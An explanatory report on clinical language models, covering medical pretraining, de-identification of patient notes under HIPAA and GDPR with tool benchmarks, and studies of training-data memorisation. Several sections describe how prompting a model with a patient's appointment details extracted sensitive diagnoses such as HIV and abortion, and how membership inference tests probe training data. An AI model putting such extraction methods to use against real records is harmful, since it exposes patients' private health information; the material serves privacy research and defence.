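In November 2026, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues gave eight Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, further pretraining on German medical web pages rather than clinical notes (*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*). The extra training narrowed the gap to larger general models on exam questions, especially for the larger adapted models. Another model, used as a judge, also preferred the adapted models' free-text answers. This preference reached 90% of its final level after about 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on the exam questions took 3.5 billion. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept rising. With so few models, the difference in speed could be chance (p = 0.06). If it is real, a model can sound medical before it has learned much medicine, and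 a hospital should not judge a specialised model by how its answers read.

Wasi (2026), in *Position*, tries to settle the question mathematically in favour of specialised models. The argument compares the total risk of a general model that does T tasks with that of a specialist that does one:

risk ratio = T × (general model's error rate ÷ specialist's error rate)

A hospital with five tasks would need five specialists, and at equal error rates their combined risk would be the same as the general model's. The general model appears five times as risky only when it is compared with a single specialist. Wasi also assumes that specialists make fewer errors, which is the point in dispute.

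Cost may determine whether a hospital trains its own model. Lehman and colleagues estimated that a small clinical model would repay the computing cost of its pretraining after processing about 40 billion tokens, because it is cheaper to run than a general model of equal accuracy. The University of Florida's health system records about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so using the model for one task on every note would take more than two years to repay the cost. Using it for several tasks would take less time. The estimate assumes that the general model stays the same. If a newer general model of the same size is more accurate, the hospital's model has to improve as well.

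Fine-tuning is easier to justify than pretraining on notes, since it costs much less and helped every model in the Lang1 study. A small fine-tuned BERT model also slightly outscored GPT-5.3 Chat in the October 2026 negation test. None of these studies tested whether pretraining on notes still helps when a hospital starts from a strong current model and fine-tunes it fully.

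## Removing identifying details: a test at Texas Children's Hospital

NYU trained Lang1 on notes from its own hospital group. Researchers who want another hospital's notes usually need the patients' consent, an ethics board's approval, or a copy without the details that identify patients. Removing those details, called de-identification, took people an average of 87 seconds a note in a study that Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) cite in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. At that rate, one person working full time would need about 2,200 years to de-identify Lang1's 180 million notes.

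Software removes identifying details much faster than people do, but it misses some. In a test on children's cancer notes from Houston, published in August 2026, the language model with the best overall score found 96.0% of the identifying details and left 211 in the text. Many of the missed details were local shorthand, which the people who prepared the reference answers had often overlooked too.

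### What the law requires

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to strip health information of identifying details so that the law no longer protects it. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The table condenses the list in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, from the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

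| What the hospital must remove | What it may keep |
|---|---|
| Names | Nothing |
| Places smaller than a state | The first three digits of a ZIP code, if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover |
| Dates tied to the patient, such as birth, admission and discharge | The year |
| Ages over 89 | Younger ages, or the label "90 or older" |
| Phone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses | Nothing |
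| Social Security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers | Nothing |
| Vehicle and device numbers, fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs | Nothing |
| "Any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code" | A code the hospital assigns so that it can find the patient again, if the code is not based on information about the patient |

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. It does not have to remove doctors' identifiers, though many tools delete doctors' names anyway. The TMA Privacy Office (2014), which dealt with privacy in US military health care, noted that hospitals need not delete every personal name, and gave physicians' names as an example.

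The second way is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even using other reasonably available information, and document the reasons. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, sets no numerical limit, because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval for the same reason. An expert can approve details that the checklist forbids, such as a patient's age in days, if the rest of the data is vague enough.

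HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains after either method. But HIPAA no longer restricts what the hospital does with the data, so it could publish the notes or use them to train a model. A third arrangement, the limited data set, keeps dates, towns and ZIP codes. HIPAA still protects that data, and the recipient must agree not to identify anyone.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. It has no checklist, so a note can lack every item on HIPAA's list and still fail the GDPR's test. Of HIPAA's two routes, the expert one is closer to the European approach.

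### What the software left behind

In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) used 100 notes about 96 patients from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Three annotators, trained by a children's cancer doctor, marked 5,322 identifiers in 97 of the notes and found none in the other three. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers and names 22%.

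The researchers gave each note to eight language models and told them to return it word for word, except for replacing anything on HIPAA's list with a label such as NAME or DATE. They also ran the notes through two purpose-built systems, OpenMed PII and Stanford's TiDE, and two simpler programs. The table shows some of the results. Most of the figures in the last column can be calculated from the recall scores.

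| System | Recall | Precision | Identifiers left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | about 90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% | about 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 211 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | about 88% | about 370 |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% | about 1,060 |
| General name finder plus text patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% | about 1,210 |
| TiDE, without its patient lists | 75.9% | about 80% | about 1,280 |
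| Text patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% | about 2,270 |

Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.92. It missed 211 identifiers, or about two of the 55 in an average note. The misses were concentrated in some notes, so the best models removed every marked identifier from about 60% of the notes, and no model did so for more than 65%. A hospital that released these notes after one pass by any of the models would therefore have exposed at least one identifier in at least a third of them.

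A surname left in a note can identify a child, while the date of a blood test reveals little by itself. Averaged over five runs, Sonnet found about 93% of the names, which implies that it missed roughly 85 mentions. The number of exposed patients would be smaller, because some of the names would belong to staff and the same name can recur within a note.

TiDE got its low score without the lists of patients' real names and numbers that it normally searches for. Palacios and colleagues withheld these lists so that every system worked from the text alone. TiDE still found every medical record number, but it found only 48% of phone numbers and 16% of miscellaneous identifiers, such as internal codes, which do not follow a standard pattern.

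On a second set, 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE had the highest recall of any system, at 97.6%, again without the lists. Those notes contained mostly ordinary identifiers, and another team had assembled them for use with TiDE. The large gap on the cancer notes therefore reflects those notes as much as the tools.

### Why "TCH" stayed in the text

Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were local names for places and departments. These were 38 abbreviations for institutions, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and eight department or clinic codes.

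Most of the models left "TCH", the hospital's initials, in the sentence "Patient was seen at TCH Main Campus Hematology Center". The initials look like medical shorthand in a note full of abbreviations, although the rest of the sentence makes their meaning fairly clear. The models' instructions listed HIPAA's categories but didn't mention that a hospital's initials might belong to one. HHS guidance had already warned that when only a few employees know what an acronym means, the people removing identifiers may delete too much or too little.

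It is debatable whether the law requires removing "TCH". Palacios and colleagues rely on the checklist's last item, the catch-all for unique characteristics, and on the expert standard. But a hospital that treats many thousands of children is hardly a unique characteristic of any one of them. The checklist's ban on places smaller than a state seems a firmer basis, since the name of a hospital or building reveals the city. Their practical argument is stronger, because a named hospital, a rare cancer and a treatment date could together identify one child.

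To help Sonnet catch local identifiers, the researchers added four categories to its instructions, with examples of wrong and right answers for each: names of staff next to their qualifications, pager numbers, names and abbreviations of institutions, and names of buildings. Sonnet then caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed, or 79%. Its overall recall rose less, from an average of 95.8% to 97.5%, because most of its misses had been ordinary dates, names and numbers. Unlike the rare abbreviations in MedLingo, local names need no extra training text, because the hospital can list them.

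The longer instructions also made Sonnet delete more ordinary text, so its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. A third version added examples of what to keep, such as drug doses and test results, which raised precision to 82.9% with recall at 96.9%. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes. The new instructions did not help every model, since MiniMax M2.5 lost 14 points of recall with the added categories.

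Some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct deletions. While testing systems in which one model checked another's work, the researchers noticed that the models kept deleting local terms that the annotators had not marked. They found 414 such deletions. An expert reviewed 49 of them, covering 22 different terms, and judged all 49 to be identifiers. The annotators had been trained on local identifiers but still missed operating room codes, such as "WC OR", and abbreviations that they presumably saw every day.

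The researchers then marked those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the first set of instructions, Sonnet's recall on these notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7% because it had missed nearly all of the added identifiers. With the third set, its recall was 98.1%. The size of the drop can't be generalized to all 100 notes, since these ten were the worst cases and the models had flagged the missing terms. But the test shows that a model can score high recall while missing a whole class of identifiers if the people who wrote the answers missed it too.

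None of the 14 more elaborate systems had a higher F1 score than a single pass with good instructions. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) found a more serious problem with asking a model to check its own work. Google's Gemma 4 picked out identifiers well, but when asked to confirm its findings, it rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

### What gets deleted by mistake

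A program can reach perfect recall by deleting the whole note, so a fair test must also measure what the program removes unnecessarily. The following entry, invented for illustration, is from a children's cancer ward.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Dr Hodgkin reviewed 3/4. Hodgkin lymphoma, day 8 of chemo, febrile. |
| Identifiers removed | Dr NAME reviewed DATE. Hodgkin lymphoma, day 8 of chemo, febrile. |
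| Too much removed | Dr NAME reviewed DATE. NAME lymphoma, DATE of chemo, febrile. |

The last version no longer gives the type of lymphoma or how long after chemotherapy the fever began. A software search for patients with Hodgkin lymphoma would miss this patient, and a study of fevers after treatment could not use the entry.

Even correct removal can delete useful information. In Agrawal's example of a patient who stopped a drug after four days, following the checklist would remove the day and month from both dates, so the record would no longer show how long she took it. Stanford researchers preserve such intervals by moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a collection of 1,381 notes and replaced names with believable invented ones. If the software misses a real name, a reader may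 not be able to tell it from the invented names around it.

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of accidental damage. The researchers ran several tools on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For three tools on each collection, they sampled 500 deletions that the tool should not have made. A physician and a computer scientist decided which deletions changed the clinical content, and physicians then rated the impact of each change as low or high.

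The last column below is a rough estimate, obtained by applying the share in each sample to all of the tool's wrong deletions.

| Notes | Tool | Changed clinical content, of 500 | Rated high impact | All wrong deletions (words or parts of words) | Estimated total that changed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 67 | 2,404 | 430 |
| Alberta letters | Deidentify, adapted | 22 | 15 | 18,485 | 810 |
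| Alberta letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 29,609 | 830 |
| MIMIC-III | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 16,532 | 8,700 |
| MIMIC-III | Llama 3.3 70B | 252 | 195 | 50,158 | 25,300 |
| MIMIC-III | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 31,381 | 27,900 |

The share of wrong deletions that were harmful ranged from 3% to 89%, and physicians rated most of the harmful ones as high impact. These shares are misleading on their own. On the Alberta letters, Llama had the highest share but made so few wrong deletions that it probably did the least damage. The other two tools deleted many things that did not matter. Removing a doctor's or clinic's name counted as a mistake because the researchers had decided to keep those names in these letters, but it rarely changed the medical content.

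The models ranked differently on MIMIC-III, where ClinicalBERT made the fewest harmful deletions. It had an advantage because its developers had trained it on MIMIC notes, but it still made an estimated total of about four harmful deletions per summary, compared with about 13 for Llama.

When identifiers are rare, a tool with low precision can still remove little other text. Burkin tested a combination of Gemma 4, a smaller trained model and fixed rules on nursing notes from Boston in November 2026. The system ran on one workstation, so no text had to leave the building. It found 98.9% of the identifiers, missing 10 of 889, with a precision of only 54%. Nearly half of its deletions were therefore wrong, but they removed only 0.57% of the other text. A version without the smaller model found 96.5% of the identifiers with 83% precision and removed 0.15% of the other text. Philter, an older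 tool based on rules and word lists, removed 7.8% and found fewer identifiers than either version. The figures for removed text count characters, so they do not show whether the lost text was a greeting or a diagnosis.

### Tools that fail at another hospital

A de-identification program's accuracy on one hospital's notes is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. In *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) ran six of these programs on six collections of notes. The table shows the share of words in people's names that three of the programs found. RoBERTa is a small language model trained on the i2b2 2014 notes, and the other two use rules and dictionaries.

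| Notes | RoBERTa | PyDeID | PhysioNet-deid |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014 | 72% | 94% | 81% |
| Nursing notes, Boston | 39% | 97% | 97% |
| Pathology reports, Australia | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| Radiology reports, Hamilton, Ontario | 63% | 93% | 68% |
| Children's radiology reports, Toronto | 14% | 57% | 50% |

The gap on the Boston nursing notes, 39% against 97%, probably overstates the advantage of dictionaries over machine learning, because the developers of both dictionary programs had built them on notes from the same Boston hospital. On the Toronto reports, the better of the two found 57% of the name words, and no other program found more. Moore and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned where names usually appear. In its training notes, most names are at the top, near the record number, whereas in the nursing notes and the Toronto reports they can be anywhere.

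Dictionary tools can depend heavily on local knowledge. In Burkin's tests, PhysioNet-deid lost about 11 points of recall on the Boston nursing notes without its list of hospitals. A trained model's recall can also vary within one hospital. A de-identifier from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania found 96% of the identifiers in the nursing notes but 74% of those in discharge summaries from the same hospital. Almost all of the difference came from names. Burkin had inserted artificial names where the originals were missing, so real summaries might be easier.

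Combining tools catches more identifiers but also causes many unnecessary deletions. When Moore and colleagues deleted everything that either RoBERTa or PyDeID flagged, recall across all kinds of identifier reached 98% on the nursing notes. The reported F1 implies a precision of about 18%, so more than four out of five deletions were unnecessary.

The ability to find hospital names transfers especially badly from one set of notes to another. Posada and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label about 13,000 Stanford notes and trained a small model on the results. The small model found 79% of the hospital names in a separate set of Stanford notes, but only 39% in the i2b2 notes. For doctors' names, it found 90% and 85% respectively. The researchers also tested four large models from 2025, and none found more than 66% of the locations in the Stanford notes.

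Zambare and colleagues found better transfer between hospitals. Their BERT model, fine-tuned on 1,000 MIMIC summaries, had a recall of 99% on other MIMIC notes and 98% on the Alberta letters. But the same program had generated the replacement names and addresses for both collections, which made the test easier. When the researchers had the program generate names, addresses and phone numbers typical of other cultures, BERT's recall fell to between 75% for Bengali identifiers and 83% for French ones, so patients whose names were unusual in the training data would have had less protection.

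A large general model, Llama 3.3 70B, kept its recall at 95% or above, but it deleted more ordinary text than BERT and processed about 10 words a second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT. Retraining BERT on identifiers from many cultures fixed most of the problem. Its recall was at least 97.5% even on identifiers from cultures the researchers had left out of its training. Variety in the training data seems to matter more here than model size.

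### Whether a note without names is anonymous

Another invented note reads "16F, state junior swimming champion, osteosarcoma L femur, dad is mayor." It contains no name, date or record number, but many people in her town would recognize her. The catch-all item on HIPAA's list arguably covers details like these, and HHS gives "President of the local university" as an example of what an expert might remove. Software that looks for names and numbers would leave these details in. A hospital that noticed them would have actual knowledge that the note could identify her and could not rely on the checklist, but nobody reads millions of notes one by one to find such details.

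Critics of de-identification argue that a medical history can be as distinctive as a name. Palacios and colleagues cite research in which a patient's diagnoses, or the set of hospitals the patient had visited, could single out a record. In another study they cite, news reports were enough to link some people to hospital records that omitted names but still gave the hospital and the doctor. They also cite recent work in which language models tried to re-identify cleaned notes, and some notes remained vulnerable even after processing with strong tools. Palacios and colleagues did not try to re-identify anyone themselves, so their recall figures do not measure this risk.

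Those who accept the remaining risk reply that a distinctive record isn't necessarily identifiable. HHS explains that identifying a patient also requires another source that contains the name, and a way to match the two. Blood pressure readings may be unique to one patient, but few people have access to another record of them. Demographic details are riskier because they appear in public registers. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half of US residents, whereas year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%. By that measure, the checklist greatly reduces the risk. Sharing notes also has a public benefit to weigh against the remaining risk. Moore and colleagues cite a British citizens' jury as evidence that people will accept sharing for the common good if the notes are fully de-identified.

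The reply works better for tables of test results than for notes. A note may mention a car crash, a job or a family quarrel, and a newspaper or a neighbour can supply the name. HHS cautions that the lack of a matching source today does not guarantee protection later. Language models may also make it easier to search for a match, which would weaken any risk estimate an expert made a few years ago.

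Sharing notes with a few researchers who have signed an agreement not to identify anyone is much less risky than posting them on the internet. Expert determination accounts for that difference, but the checklist applies the same standard to both. Hospitals differ in how much risk they will accept. Stanford has released the SHIELD collection of real notes with invented identifiers. Palacios and colleagues published their software and instructions, but they will not share the Texas notes, even on request.

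## What a model trained on notes can reveal: the American Family Cohort study

A hospital that refuses to share its notes may still want to share a model trained on them. The model file contains billions of numbers and no notes, but a language model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. A June 2026 study of a model trained on American family doctors' notes found that someone who knew the routine details of a patient's latest appointment could usually obtain text from that patient's record, and sometimes learn of an abortion or an HIV infection. Someone who knew only public facts learned almost nothing.

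### Why copied sentences are easier to memorise

Training consists of many small adjustments that make a model better at predicting the next word. A sentence that appears once usually has little effect. If it appears dozens of times, the adjustments add up, and the model may learn to complete it exactly from the first few words. This memorisation does harm when the sentence is about one person, but some of it is useful, since a model ought to reproduce a standard drug dose accurately.

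Copy-forward repeats those sentences across a patient's notes. Suppose a doctor writes "HIV dx 2011, stable on meds" once, and colleagues copy it into the patient's next 13 notes. If a developer trains a model on all the notes three times, the sentence appears 42 times in training. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount.

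Small edits to the copies offer little protection. In one experiment in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of a passage in a model's training text, each with four tokens changed, and tested how well they could tell that the model had trained on the passage. The AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that a copy with 10% of its content changed has 60% to 80% of the effect of an exact one. Rewording may protect even less in future. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), Kazdan, Levi and colleagues found that passages with the same meaning act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

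How much a model memorises a text also depends on how much other text it trains on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies, book passages and test questions in the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, repeating each text up to 256 times. The models memorised the planted texts less when the training data had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. They also tended to forget texts that appeared only early in training. Hospitals, by contrast, often take a finished general model and train it on their notes last.

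### How the researchers separated memory from guesswork

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues further pretrained Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small practices in 44 states, through a national collection of primary care records called the American Family Cohort. The researchers left names and other identifiers in the notes, which totaled about a billion tokens. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), HIV or a past abortion.

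The researchers then had the model generate notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information. At the lowest level, they gave it public facts such as age and occupation. Next they added the patient's name, and then a list of medicines. A further level consisted of routine appointment details, which a billing clerk, a relative or anyone who found a reminder might know. The highest levels also included parts of the patient's latest note. At every level, the researchers removed medicines that would reveal the diagnosis, or excluded patients whose note excerpts mentioned it.

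A correct diagnosis in the output does not prove that the model memorised anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained on coded hospital records instead of notes. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, a reasonable medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old about whom it had little information beyond a history of falls. The researchers flagged that prediction as suspicious, but alcohol is a common cause of falls, so the model could have inferred it too.

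Ronaghi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing patients inside and outside the training data. For each diagnosis, they selected four groups of 100 patients.

| | Notes in the training data | Notes not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Has the diagnosis | 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Does not have it | 100 patients | 100 patients |

The researchers matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. If the model's predictions rely only on patterns from similar people, it should be equally accurate for both groups. If it is more accurate for the patients whose notes it was trained on, the difference probably comes from that training. Later corrections to some of the labels made the groups slightly unequal.

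### What the model revealed

The table shows AUROC scores for patients whose notes were in the training data.

| Diagnosis | Public facts | Public facts, name and medicines | Appointment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| HIV | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| PTSD | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Anxiety | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Depression | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

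With public facts alone, the average score was 0.53, close to guessing, and the model did no better for patients in its training data than for others. Adding the patient's name and medicines raised a few scores, but the average advantage for patients in the training data was only 0.02, so most of the improvement came from inferences the model drew from the added details. With appointment details, the advantage rose to 0.22 on average, 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. For HIV, the model was close to guessing about patients it had not trained on.

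Ronaghi and colleagues calculated the AUROC figures only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. With appointment details, 76 of 200 outputs mentioned abortion and 62 of 200 mentioned HIV. The published figures imply that the model correctly revealed about 58 of the 101 abortions and falsely reported one among the other 99 patients. It revealed HIV in about 31 of the 91 patients who had it, with no false reports among the other 109. Most of the patients with HIV were therefore not exposed in this test, but the model's reports of HIV were all correct.

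An attacker could not be as confident outside the test, because nearly half of the tested patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of patients in the training data. Among 10,000 patients like those in the training data, about 90 would have HIV, and the model would reveal about 31 of them. If it also attributed HIV to 1% of the others, it would produce 99 false reports. The test found no such errors in 109 patients, but that is too few patients to rule out a 1% error rate. At that rate, about three-quarters of the model's HIV reports would be wrong, which would give patients with HIV some protection but harm those falsely reported to have it.

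Another language model, GPT-5, first marked the outputs, but it inferred diagnoses from symptoms too readily. The researchers therefore reviewed all 1,084 outputs it had marked positive on symptoms alone and changed 890 of them to negative. The scores above include these corrections.

### How much of the copied text was private

The researchers also measured word-for-word copying, counting a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's training notes. When they supplied public facts, 4.8% of the average output was memorised. When they supplied appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one such run, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, so details of one visit could bring up text from other visits. At the highest level, where the researchers supplied a substantial part of the latest note, 85.6% of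 the average output was memorised.

Much of the memorised text was harmless. With appointment details, 36% of the memorised tokens came from templates, such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". In the part of the note that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. Of the memorised passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in those of more than 8,000 patients, so they reveal little about any one person. Text from the patient's history, however, was mostly specific and revealing.

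Templates may also help explain the low scores for depression and anxiety. One standard line in these notes lists the patient as negative for both, along with crying spells and mood swings. A model that copies this line for a patient with depression gives the wrong answer.

Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copy-forward probably amplified memorisation, but their evidence is only suggestive. Of the memorised passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. However, repetition is common in any patient's record, and they do not report how often comparable passages that the model did not memorise were repeated. The other 62.5% appeared in only one note, so the model could evidently memorise private text without copy-forward, after training on it three times.

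### Why this is close to a worst case

The study's design made exposure more likely or more harmful than in ordinary use. The notes kept their identifiers, so the model could link a person directly to a medical history. Every patient had a sensitive diagnosis, so there was more to reveal. Selecting these patients gives an upper bound on the harm, as the researchers intended, but does not necessarily make the model memorise a larger share of each record.

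The number of training passes probably also affected how much the model revealed. After each of the three passes, the researchers measured how well the model predicted notes from 566 other patients. Its error on those notes rose from 0.409 after the first pass to 0.420 and then 0.447, while its error on the training notes kept falling. The privacy results come from the final version, which was the best at reproducing its training notes. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably have had a model that predicted new notes better and revealed less.

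Stopping training early does not solve the problem, however. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to diagnose patients from 10,000 Yale hospital records. In the model they tracked, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. The version that diagnoses best may therefore already have memorised a good deal.

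The upper bound applies only to this model and these notes, and other models could reveal more. Li and colleagues found that larger models memorise more. After training on clinical guidelines, a 70-billion-parameter model reproduced a 30-token run in 21.8% of tests, compared with 10.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The American Family Cohort model was also not trained as a chatbot. Such training might make a model less likely to reproduce notes, or more likely to give someone's diagnosis when asked.

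### Why a 2021 study found almost nothing

Five years earlier, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* and got a more reassuring answer. Because MIMIC-III is de-identified, they filled in the missing patient names with invented ones, then trained versions of BERT on the notes. They gave the model a name and measured how well it ranked the patient's real conditions above others.

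The standard version scored 0.61 on diagnosis codes. A list that ranked conditions only by how common they were scored 0.93, so anyone trying to learn about a patient would have done better with the list. Inserting the patient's name before every sentence in their notes barely changed the model's score (0.62).

The researchers also trained a second program to find links between patients and conditions in BERT's internal representations. It scored 0.92 with the names and 0.93 without them, because it had mostly learned which conditions are common. When the researchers tried to tell which names BERT had trained on, they did no better than chance.

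The models had changed by 2026. BERT learns to fill in missing words, whereas Qwen learns to continue a text, which makes it much better suited to reproducing a note. Qwen is also far larger. Lehman and colleagues had warned that both differences could increase the risk, and their attempt to generate text from BERT was inconclusive.

The notes also differed. Only 10.2% of the MIMIC notes in the study mentioned the patient's name, and 0.3% of sentences included a surname. The American Family Cohort notes follow a template that puts the appointment details at the top, directly before the reason for the visit. A model trained on many such notes is repeatedly trained to continue from those details to the patient's history.

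The two studies also agree more than they first appear to. The 2021 researchers gave the model little more than a name. In the 2026 study, a name and public facts still revealed almost nothing that the model could not have guessed. The large increase came when the researchers added appointment details, which the 2021 study did not try. No study has changed the model, the notes and the outsider's knowledge one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the difference in results.

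Results from Li and colleagues support the view that newer models memorise notes more readily. When given the start of a text from MIMIC-III, MeLLaMA 13B reproduced a 30-token run in 15.3% of their tests, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2 7B, a smaller general model from the family that MeLLaMA was built on. The training on MIMIC notes that led MeLLaMA 13B to memorise particular notes also gave it the knowledge of hospital shorthand that helped it so much on the MedLingo abbreviation test.

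Their fine-tuned Yale model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information in 10,000 outputs. These included 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations, though some of the names may have been doctors'. The researchers prompted the model with part of the patient's record, so an outsider would first need access to some of that record. The American Family Cohort study is more worrying because its prompts needed only appointment details.

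### Removing duplicates

If repetition causes memorisation, developers can remove repeated text before training. One study of web text, cited in *Merlin*, found that removing exact duplicates reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. But *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found only a slight reduction in Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers had trained the deduplicated versions on the smaller collection that remained one and a half times, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

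Duplicated text is harder to remove from clinical notes than from web pages. A copied paragraph usually appears beside new information, so deleting the whole note would lose that information, while deleting only the paragraph would leave gaps. Software that looks for exact matches also misses copied text that clinicians have edited. None of these studies measured how deduplication affects accuracy on clinical tasks. Keeping one copy of each passage may limit any loss of accuracy, but it would also keep the 62.5% of revealing passages that appeared in a single note.

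### De-identifying the notes first

Removing identifiers before training would probably have prevented much of the exposure in the American Family Cohort study, since most appointment details are on HIPAA's list of identifiers. Without them, the model would have had little chance of linking a particular person to a history. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this, and de-identification software misses some identifiers, as the tests in Texas showed.

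Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that their software had missed. Of these, 23 were the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list, so the software missed at most seven identifiers that HIPAA covers. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including family relationships, addictions and treatments. De-identification would leave many of these in the notes.

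Software can also rewrite indirect identifiers, which are details such as an unusual job that might identify a person when combined. *DP-IPI* (2026) tested this on admission notes from MIMIC-III, using random substitutions to protect privacy. When the software rewrote only the indirect identifiers, models trained on the notes did about as well on four prediction tasks as models trained on the original de-identified notes. Rewriting the full text reduced accuracy more, especially at the strictest privacy settings. However, selective rewriting protects only the details that the software detects.

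It is also hard to measure how much such cleaning helps. In a common test called membership inference, an evaluator tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy Preserving* (2024) found that one of the best such tests showed no benefit from replacing identifiers in the training data of a clinical BERT model. The test looks for signs of a whole record, which remains recognisable after its names change. A hospital that relied on this test could wrongly conclude that replacing names was pointless.

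### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach, limiting how much any one training record can influence the model. Formally, for any set of possible results of training:

chance with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without the record + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0 and δ is negligible, including the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, including the record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 6, the limit is about 403 times. That is a weak guarantee in theory, but real attacks usually achieve far less than the limit.

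To provide the guarantee, developers calculate the adjustment that each training record would make to the model, cap its size and add random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of any one record, but it also hides rare, genuine patterns, so accuracy falls.

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They compared how much performance was lost under three differentially private methods. Without differential privacy, the micro F1 was 0.52.

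| Private method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on real notes with noise | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Train it on artificial notes from a larger private model | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Train it on artificial notes and a larger private model's predictions | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The best private method kept only 63% of the ordinary model's score of 0.52. That loss matters more because the original score was not strong; ACE-ICD, the coding system that spelled out abbreviations, reached 0.75 on a similar task. The private method also took 38 to 49 hours to train, compared with three for the ordinary model.

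In return, membership inference did no better than chance against the private models. It scored only 0.57 against the unprotected one, so by this measure the hospital would have given up a great deal of accuracy to remove a small risk. But some patients may be much easier to identify than the average suggests. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes a 2026 study that found membership inference more effective against diagnostic models than earlier research had indicated. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) reports that people from underrepresented groups may face higher risks.

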